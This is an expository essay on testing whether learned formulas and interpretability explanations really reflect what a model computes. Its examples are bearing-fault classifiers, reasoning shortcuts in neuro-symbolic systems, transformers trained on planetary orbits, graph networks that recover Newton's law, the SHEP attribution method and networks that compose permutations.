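In 2015, vibration specialists applied three established diagnostic techniques to the entire CWRU dataset to find out which recordings show the expected signs of damage. Their results can be used to check learned formulas one recording at a time. If a formula correctly classifies a fault in a recording where classical analysis finds no sign of it, the formula depends on either a subtler trace of the damage or a shortcut. Tian and colleagues used only about ten of the recordings, so this check would take little work.

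### Right rules with the wrong meanings

A predicate can also rely on a shortcut. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which recognises concepts, with logical rules that use them. Suppose a driving system's rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network is trained only on labels for whether to stop. The network may classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop for both.

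*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), this can happen whenever the rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), which builds on work by Marconato and colleagues, warns that training accuracy can't reveal the problem and that test accuracy may not either.

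The same thing could happen with a rule that reports bearing damage if the vibration "repeats regularly" and the structure "rings strongly". The network might have swapped the two meanings, so that its "repeats" output detects ringing and its "rings" output detects repetition.

| Machine | Really repeats | Really rings | Network's "repeats" | Network's "rings" | Verdict, swapped or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
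| Pitted bearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Damage |
| Pump with collapsing bubbles | No | Yes | Yes | No | No damage |
| Unbalanced shaft | Yes | No | No | Yes | No damage |
| Quiet, healthy machine | No | No | No | No | No damage |

The rule and all four verdicts are correct because "and" gives the same result in either order. The swap causes errors only when somebody uses the predicates for another purpose. For example, an engineer might add a rule that a machine needs its shaft balanced if the vibration repeats but doesn't ring. A technician following the network's output would then balance the pump and not the unbalanced shaft.

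Training the network on both rules at once would expose this swap, because the swap would then cause two errors. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists such multitask learning as a partial remedy. The only general remedy it gives is to train the network on labels for the concepts themselves. These labels are seldom available, but bearing engineers could use envelope analysis to label which recordings contain regular strikes. They would have to measure this in each recording, because marking every damaged bearing as "repeats regularly" would duplicate the existing labels, and the network could predict them with the same shortcut.

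The predicates of Chen, Lu and colleagues can't swap meanings in quite this way, because each compares a definite number with a threshold. But the physical names that people give them, such as "impulse energy", could be wrong. The 2024 network also learns the filters behind the predicates, which leaves more room for a mistaken name. Logic tensor networks have the original problem if they learn their concepts only from fault labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* notes that replacing strict logic with degrees of truth usually doesn't remove the shortcuts.

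### New bearings, new speeds and natural damage

The most direct test uses bearings that played no part in training. Its strength depends on the number of bearings, not on the number of pieces cut from their recordings. Suppose that a formula gives the right verdict on all of *n* new bearings, chosen at random from those it will meet in use. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then no higher than

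$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 45% for five bearings and 14% for 20, and getting it below 5% takes at least 59. Multiple pieces from the same bearing count as one bearing.

A test with new bearings can fail to reveal that the formula relies on something other than the fault if all the damaged bearings share it. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that occurs in every recording of a fault but in none of the healthy ones. Engineers could check for this by remounting a healthy bearing and recording it in the same sessions as the damaged ones. If its classification changes, the formula is responding to the mounting or the session.

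Testing a model at a new speed is less informative if the bearings are the ones it was trained on. Vieira and colleagues trained a network on naturally damaged bearings from Paderborn University under three combinations of speed, torque and force. Its AUC was 86.9% when tested on the same bearings under a fourth combination, but only 54.3% on new bearings. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the network could handle unfamiliar conditions.

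Engineers learn more about a formula from a speed test if they predict how its numbers should change. A formula that relies on a fixed interval of 6.2 milliseconds should fail at half speed until somebody doubles the interval. If it still works unchanged, it can't be relying on that interval, however well the interval matches theory.

Natural damage is a further test of the formula, because a pit cut on purpose may differ from one that formed in service. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) warns that the artificial CWRU defects are much easier to detect than the flaking and roughness that come with age. The Paderborn dataset's creators found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on natural damage, so Vieira and colleagues left out the artificial damage. However, Decker and colleagues' convolutional network did transfer from artificial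 to natural outer-race damage at a constant speed.

Cutting a pit can also leave other traces on a bearing. If the experimenter has to take the bearing apart to cut the pit and then reassemble it, they should also take apart and reassemble the healthy bearings, much as a surgical trial may include a sham operation. Otherwise, the learned formula could detect reassembly rather than the pit.

### The variable-speed experiment of 2020

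Chen, Liu and Chen partly covered the speed test in their second experiment, in which the shaft turned between about 10 and 28 times a second. They cut the signals for inner-race and outer-race damage into 600 quarter-second pieces each, 400 for training and 200 for testing.

They also varied how many frequency components they split the signal into. The test error was 2.5% with four components, 2.3% with eight (about nine wrong pieces out of 400) and 4.5% with sixteen. With the strongest added noise, the error with eight components rose to 5.3%, compared with 7.0% for a support vector machine.

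Flattening the spectrum beforehand ruled out one shortcut, the strength of the ringing in a given band, but what the formulas did use is less clear. The strike rate alone would often have been ambiguous, because the formulas had no information about speed. If the bearings had the same proportions as the one in the CWRU motor, an inner-race pit would produce between 54 and 152 strikes a second over this range of speeds, and an outer-race pit between 36 and 100, so a rate of 80 could come from either.

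They may have used another real sign of damage, such as the way bursts from an inner-race pit grow and fade with each turn, or they may have used a difference between the recordings. If the shaft was speeding up in most of one recording and slowing down in most of the other, the energy would tend to arrive later in the pieces from the first, whatever the damage, and the second temporal moment would reflect this.

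The experiment covered a wide range of speeds but held none out for testing, and it did not include a prediction of how a formula should change with speed. The training and test pieces came from the same signals, so it did not test new bearings. It also did not compare seeded with natural damage.

### Changing the strike rate and keeping the energy

A simulated signal can separate the strike rate from the energy in a resonance band, which is difficult to do on a real machine. The simplest version adds up identical bursts of ringing, one every *T* seconds:

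$$x(t) = A\sum_k h(t - kT) \qquad h(t) = e^{-\beta t}\sin(2\pi f_r t)\ \text{ for } t \ge 0$$

Here *A* sets the strength of the bursts, β how quickly they die away and *f*ᵣ the frequency of the ringing. If each burst fades before the next begins, the average power in the band is proportional to *A*²/*T*. To change the time between strikes from *T* to *T*′ without changing the power, one has to adjust the strength to

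$$A' = A\sqrt{T'/T}$$

In the CWRU motor, moving from the inner-race spacing of 6.17 milliseconds to the outer-race spacing of 9.31 requires bursts that are 23% stronger. The opposite edit keeps the spacing and moves the ringing to another band. The two edits should have opposite effects on a formula that reports inner-race damage:

| Edit to a signal with an inner-race pit | If the formula depends on the strike rate | If it depends on energy in the original band |
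|---|---|---|
| Outer-race spacing, same power in the band | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |
| Same spacing, ringing moved to another band | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |

The stronger bursts alone could also change the result if the formula has a threshold for peaks. Testing a third signal, with bursts 23% stronger at the original spacing, would show whether this had happened.

Real recordings contain background vibration that this simple signal lacks, and a learned formula might behave oddly without it. Engineers could add noise from a healthy machine, or cut the bursts out of a real recording and space them differently. Chen, Liu and Chen simulated an inner-race signal to introduce their method, so they already had the basic tools for such a test. None of the three bearing papers reports changing the strike rate and running a formula again.

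### Does a readable formula make shortcuts easier to find?

Defenders of learned formulas can reply that any classifier may learn a shortcut, and that people at least have a chance to notice the shortcut when the classifier is readable. Their best example is the asthma rule, because doctors could see at once that something was wrong with it.

Short formulas may also be less able to rely on shortcuts. Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings with three features that weakly indicated damage and 48 strong features that each only identified one bearing. A classifier using just the damage features could be right at most 90.3% of the time. Logistic regression, which weighs all 51 features together, beat this limit on new samples from the training bearings by recognising individual bearings. A decision tree that could check only three features in a row had less capacity to memorise individual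 bearings. When training included at least four bearings, the tree did better than logistic regression on new bearings.

A formula with two or three clauses has a similar limit, but the limit helps only when the training data includes many bearings. If each fault appears in only one bearing, a single clause is enough to recognise that bearing.

Reading the formula may not help much either. The asthma rule used a word that doctors understood, and it contradicted their training. But a shortcut from a tight housing would appear in a bearing formula as high energy in some band, which is what a specialist expects from real damage. The data description shows that the MFPT recordings differ in sampling rate, but Tian and colleagues print no formulas for those recordings.

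The reply is stronger as a claim about testing. Vieira and colleagues had to compare their opaque network's 45 most influential weights with the features of many recordings to find out what it had memorised. The inner-race rule of Chen, Liu and Chen depends on only one quantity and one threshold, 0.2. An engineer could mount a healthy bearing at several degrees of tightness and measure how close the quantity comes to 0.2 each time. Even if the rule never raised a false alarm, changes in that distance would show whether the mounting was pushing it towards one.

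## What tests on systems with a known law have found

Nobody can write down the complete law that links a real bearing's vibration to its damage, because the mounting, the sensor and the rest of the machine all affect the signal. In a simulation, researchers choose the law themselves, so they can compare a learned formula with the true one term by term instead of asking an expert whether it looks right. This comparison shows whether the formula is true of the system, but not whether the network uses it.

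### Five wrong laws of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other phenomena. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's physics.

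Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. The network had 109 million parameters and learned to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the positions. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

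Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task. It now had to output the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. To find out which law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short algebraic formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance, the true law is

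$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was close. Two of them were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

The formula with two cosines ignores distance, and its largest value is less than twice its smallest. In the simulated systems, planets orbited at average distances from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and that range alone makes the true force vary by a factor of nearly 20,000. The sine formula makes the force rise and fall repeatedly as the planet moves away.

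Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion probably gives the formulas too much weight. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems, and a network with fixed weights computes a single function. If a search returns five unrelated formulas for one function, the most likely reason is that no short formula fits it well. The result is good evidence that the network's answers don't follow Newton's law, but the formulas don't show how the network computes those answers.

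As a control, they ran the same search on a much simpler model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method can work. But the simple model contained no law of gravity either. For each new case, it found the two most similar cases among its examples and based its answer on their forces. Symbolic regression only describes a model's answers, and a good enough table of stored answers will fit the law too. A formula can therefore match a known law perfectly even if the model never calculates that law.

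Another result shows how misleading a loose match can be. Vafa and colleagues trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search returned

$$F \propto \frac{m_1}{e^{r}}$$

Someone who knew only roughly how gravity works might accept this formula, since its force grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. The formula is fairly accurate between distances of 1 and 2, where its force falls to 37% of its initial value instead of the correct 25%. Between distances of 10 and 20, the true force again falls to 25%, but the formula's force falls to about 1/22,000 of its initial value. Most of the bearing formulas match theory about as loosely, and there is no exact law for checking whether they fail under other conditions.

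### The inductive bias probe

When several patterns fit the data, a learning method has to prefer some over others, and researchers call this preference its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test whether a network's preferences fit a given theory of the system.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line with up to five positions. The network sees only the steps. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take the walker from the first position to the second, so a network that keeps track of position should treat them alike. To test this, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compare the network's answers for new sequences. Before rescaling, the two scores are

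$$\text{respects position} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same position})$$

$$\text{distinguishes positions} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different positions})$$

A network that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on one score and terribly on the other, so both are necessary.

Orbits don't have a short list of positions, so Vafa and colleagues used random linear functions of the planet's true state, which Newtonian mechanics describes with masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network, *m*, on each small dataset *D*. For any two orbits, they then measured how similar the copies' answers were:

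$$I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

They compared this with the same quantity for a model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Results from the board game Othello show that the probe is harder to interpret without a baseline. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet on a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board, the first was 95.6% accurate and the second 75.4%. A network with a poor probe score may therefore still have learned something useful about the system, though perhaps only as much as its original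 task required. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

### What fine-tuning tests

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the network that gave the wrong forces was not quite the one that had predicted the orbits. The original network may have calculated forces in some form that fine-tuning did not reveal. Correct forces would have been ambiguous too, because a network could predict positions without using forces and learn about forces only during fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They set out to test how a model learns and extrapolates, not what its fixed internal values encode.

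Predicting positions doesn't require forces in the first place. If a planet takes a time *T* to go round an ellipse of eccentricity *e*, its position at time *t* after its closest approach to the sun follows from Kepler's equation:

$$E - e \sin E = \frac{2\pi t}{T}$$

The angle *E* determines the planet's position on the ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving this equation, so a network could in principle reproduce the simulation perfectly without computing a force.

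Another difficulty is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the positions, whereas the simple model in the control received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In a separate test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The network's predictions were still poor, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

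A similar test on a bearing-fault classifier would have the same limit. If engineers fine-tuned the classifier to output the strike rate and it learned to do so from a handful of examples, this would suggest that the network already contained something closely related to the strike rate. But its original fault classifications could still depend on a resonance band.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used linear probes to look for physical quantities inside networks without retraining them. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, with the weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. If the sum matches the quantity with an R² near 1, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

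Liu and colleagues started with the network that Vafa and colleagues had published. It divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. Before training, its codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than its codes for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without a good map of space, though they concede that the map might exist in a form linear probes miss.

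They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This preserves distances but lets small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input. After a few dozen steps, the predicted planet might fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the input during training made the networks much more robust. At every training set size, networks trained with the best amount of noise predicted orbits more accurately than networks with bins.

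Even then, the networks didn't represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions that a network can use. Newton's law needs only two. In units where the sun's gravitational parameter is 1, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{next} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{now} - \mathbf{r}_{previous} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_{now}}{|\mathbf{r}_{now}|^3}$$

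The last term contains the force per unit of mass. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and a time step of 0.2, a planet at (1, 0) should move to (0.9801, 0.1987), and this formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). A network with a long context can instead fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues probed for both. For Newton's account, they looked for the size and direction of the force. For Kepler's, they looked for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and for a vector that gives its orientation and eccentricity. These were the approximate R² values:

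| Quantity in the network | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-context network represented the force much more precisely, and the long-context network the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that context length determines whether a transformer becomes a Newtonian or a Keplerian model.

But both accounts are correct physics of the same orbits, and each quantity can be calculated from the other's ingredients. Two successive positions give a planet's distance *r* and, roughly, its speed *v*, which together fix the long half-axis *a* of its ellipse (in the same units):

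$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - v^2$$

The short-context network therefore has enough information to compute the ellipse, and the long-context network can compute the force from the latest position alone. This is probably why even the lower values in the table are about 0.9. Someone who probed the long-context network only for forces and took 0.9 as good agreement would conclude that it used Newton's law.

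The values near 1 are better evidence, but a linear probe can find information that a network doesn't use in its predictions. An intervention could test whether the short-context network uses the force. If it does, raising its internal value for one component of the force by 0.1 should shift the predicted position by 0.004 in the same or opposite direction, depending on the sign convention. A network that relied on the ellipse would respond differently. Probing a network with random weights would also help, because the force is a smooth function of the planet's position and a wide enough network might encode it fairly well without training.

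Liu and colleagues also relied on knowing the law when they designed the test. They tried a context of two because Newton's equation involves only the current and previous positions. Researchers who didn't know the law would have had no reason to stop at two, and they would have favored longer contexts, which gave better predictions. The task was also easier than Vafa and colleagues' task because all the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

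### Newton's law from a network with built-in mechanics

An earlier project did recover the full law, from observations of the real solar system. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network represents the bodies as points and the possible interactions between them as connections. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out that the parts of such a network correspond to forces and to adding forces together.

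Lemos and colleagues built this correspondence into the design. For each pair of bodies *i* and *j*, a small neural network outputs a vector **e**, and the program makes the vector in the other direction equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the vectors for each body and divides by a learned number *v*, following Newton's second law, to get the acceleration **a**:

$$\mathbf{e}_{ji} = -\mathbf{e}_{ij} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{e}_{ij}$$

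Because of this structure, **e** acts as a force and *v* as a mass. Training had to find only the force function and the masses. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the force function. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

They write that this was possible only because of the assumptions they had built in, especially Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. It also helped that the network received the logarithm of the distance and that the size of the force passed through a logarithmic scale. On such scales, an inverse-square law is a straight line with a slope of −2, which is about as easy a pattern as a network could have to learn. The design didn't fix the slope, so the network had to learn it from the data. The match is therefore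 fair evidence that the network learned how gravity weakens with distance, but no evidence that it discovered the laws of motion, which Oh and Jin would count as structure that the designers assumed.

The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the force function with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. This improves the physics but makes the formula less useful for explaining the network, because two models that make different predictions can't be computing exactly the same thing. The formula described the planets better than it described the network because symbolic regression had removed the network's mistakes.

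Researchers have used the same approach where no established formula exists. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that, in a detailed simulation, the approach produced a new formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. Accuracy on new data can show whether such a formula works, but there is no known law to compare it with.

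### Simulated machine faults

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied the idea of a known rule to machines. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, simulated vibration signals from repeated bursts of ringing and added as much noise as signal. They defined three conditions and decided which bursts belonged to each:

| Bursts | Conditions with these bursts | Frequency of the ringing | Bursts per second |
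|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three | 1.5 kHz | 50 |
| Healthy | Healthy only | Random, 1–4 kHz | Random, 20–200 |
| Fault 1 | Fault 1 only | 2.5 kHz | 100 |
| Fault 2 | Fault 2 only | 3.5 kHz | 125 |

A convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly. Chen, Dong and colleagues then tested whether their method, SHEP, could identify the reasons. SHEP is a faster version of SHAP, a popular attribution method that averages a feature's effect on the output over all combinations of the other features. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible. SHEP considers only two cases. It removes feature *i* from the signal *x* and, separately, adds that feature to background signals *X* from the dataset. If *M* is the network's output for a given verdict, the feature's contribution is

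$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(M(x) - \mathbb{E}\,M(x_{\text{without } i})\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}\,M(X_{\text{with } i}) - \mathbb{E}\,M(X)\big)\Big]$$

For a signal with fault 2, SHEP attributed the model's decision to the presence of the fault 2 bursts and the absence of the fault 1 bursts, and none of it to the shared bursts. Two simpler methods missed the contribution of the absent fault 1 bursts. SHEP's results therefore match the rules the team had written, which is a clearer success than matching a specialist's general idea of bearings.

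The rules still don't show which property of the bursts the network used. Each simulated fault had its own ringing frequency and its own strike rate, so a network could classify the faults perfectly using either one. Real faults in the same machine can ring at similar frequencies. In the Case Western Reserve recordings, the team found ringing near 2.7 and 3.5 kHz for inner-race damage and near 2.9 and 3.4 kHz for outer-race damage, while the strike rates differ far more. Swapping the strike rates of the two simulated faults would show which property the network uses.

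Knowing the rule that generated the data also doesn't establish which rule the network learned. Chen, Dong and colleagues treat the healthy bursts as a reason for the output "healthy", but a network could instead detect the two faults and output "healthy" whenever it finds neither. A faithful explanation of that network would assign the healthy bursts no importance. SHEP assigned them a little, which the team counts as a strength because it agrees with the simulated rule, but it would be an error if the network detects only the faults.

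The team compared the attributions with the simulated rules visually. Its numerical score was the cosine similarity between SHEP's and SHAP's attributions, which is 1 when the two sets have the same pattern. This score measures how well SHEP approximates SHAP, the slower method. If SHAP is wrong about a network, a close approximation to it will be wrong too.

On the Case Western Reserve recordings, a network of the same design reached 100% accuracy, and most similarities between SHEP and SHAP were above 0.8. The test included no new bearings. Chen, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are hard to evaluate on real data such as these, which lack a known fault logic. They first identified the typical frequencies of each condition from the recordings, then judged whether the attributions highlighted them.

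### Three accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Networks that learn a small mathematical task are easier to study because researchers can check every possible input. One such task is to combine two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs to check.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained how small networks do this with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns each shuffle *a* into a matrix ρ(*a*). Carrying out one shuffle after another then corresponds to multiplying their matrices. According to their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

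$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace (tr) of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. It is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

Evidence from the network also supported the account given by Chughtai and colleagues. Scores of this kind, for just two sets of matrices, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the product of the main matrices, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the parts that the account treated as irrelevant did not worsen its performance.

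Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each hidden unit helps determine whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular set, called a coset, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to position 5. One half of the unit's input depends on where the first shuffle puts card 1, and the other half depends on which position the second shuffle moves to position 5. If these are the same position, the two halves cancel. There are 25 such sets, one for each pairing of a card with a position, and knowing which of them contain the combined shuffle is enough to identify it.

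Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. They also proved that units which respond to these sets will tend to produce the patterns that representation theory predicts. Most of the earlier evidence therefore fitted both accounts. To test their own, they altered 128 trained networks in ways that should either break or preserve the cancellation:

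| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the codes for the first and second shuffle | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one half of the input | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both halves | 100% |
| Make each hidden unit output the absolute value of its input | 100% |

The last change, taking the absolute value of each unit's input, had the most striking effect. The units normally output zero for any negative input, so a negative sum looks the same as one that cancels to zero. The absolute value distinguishes the two, and the average error measure fell from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². The matrix account gave no reason to expect such an improvement.

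But these interventions were less decisive than they seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network that could not have been working as Stander and colleagues described, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. Méloux and colleagues' results on tiny logic networks also support this conclusion.

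Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that combines the other two. The matrices rearrange a small set of points, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its four corners, and the hidden units use these points. This also explains why the networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit uses one hidden unit for each pair of points, so the common type, which needs only five points, takes 25 units, while the rarer type needs ten points and takes 100.

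They also tested the explanation more strictly, by using it to prove how accurate a network is. A program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far the right answer's score is above the other answers' scores in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the gap is greater than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

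Trying all 14,400 pairs would also establish the accuracy, but a good explanation should make the proof faster. Across 100 networks, the program based on Wu and colleagues' explanation took about a third as long as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. A similar program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't regard that failure as strong evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too cautious. All the networks they examined had both the matrix patterns and the coset patterns, but 45 of the 100 departed from the combined account in ways the researchers could identify.
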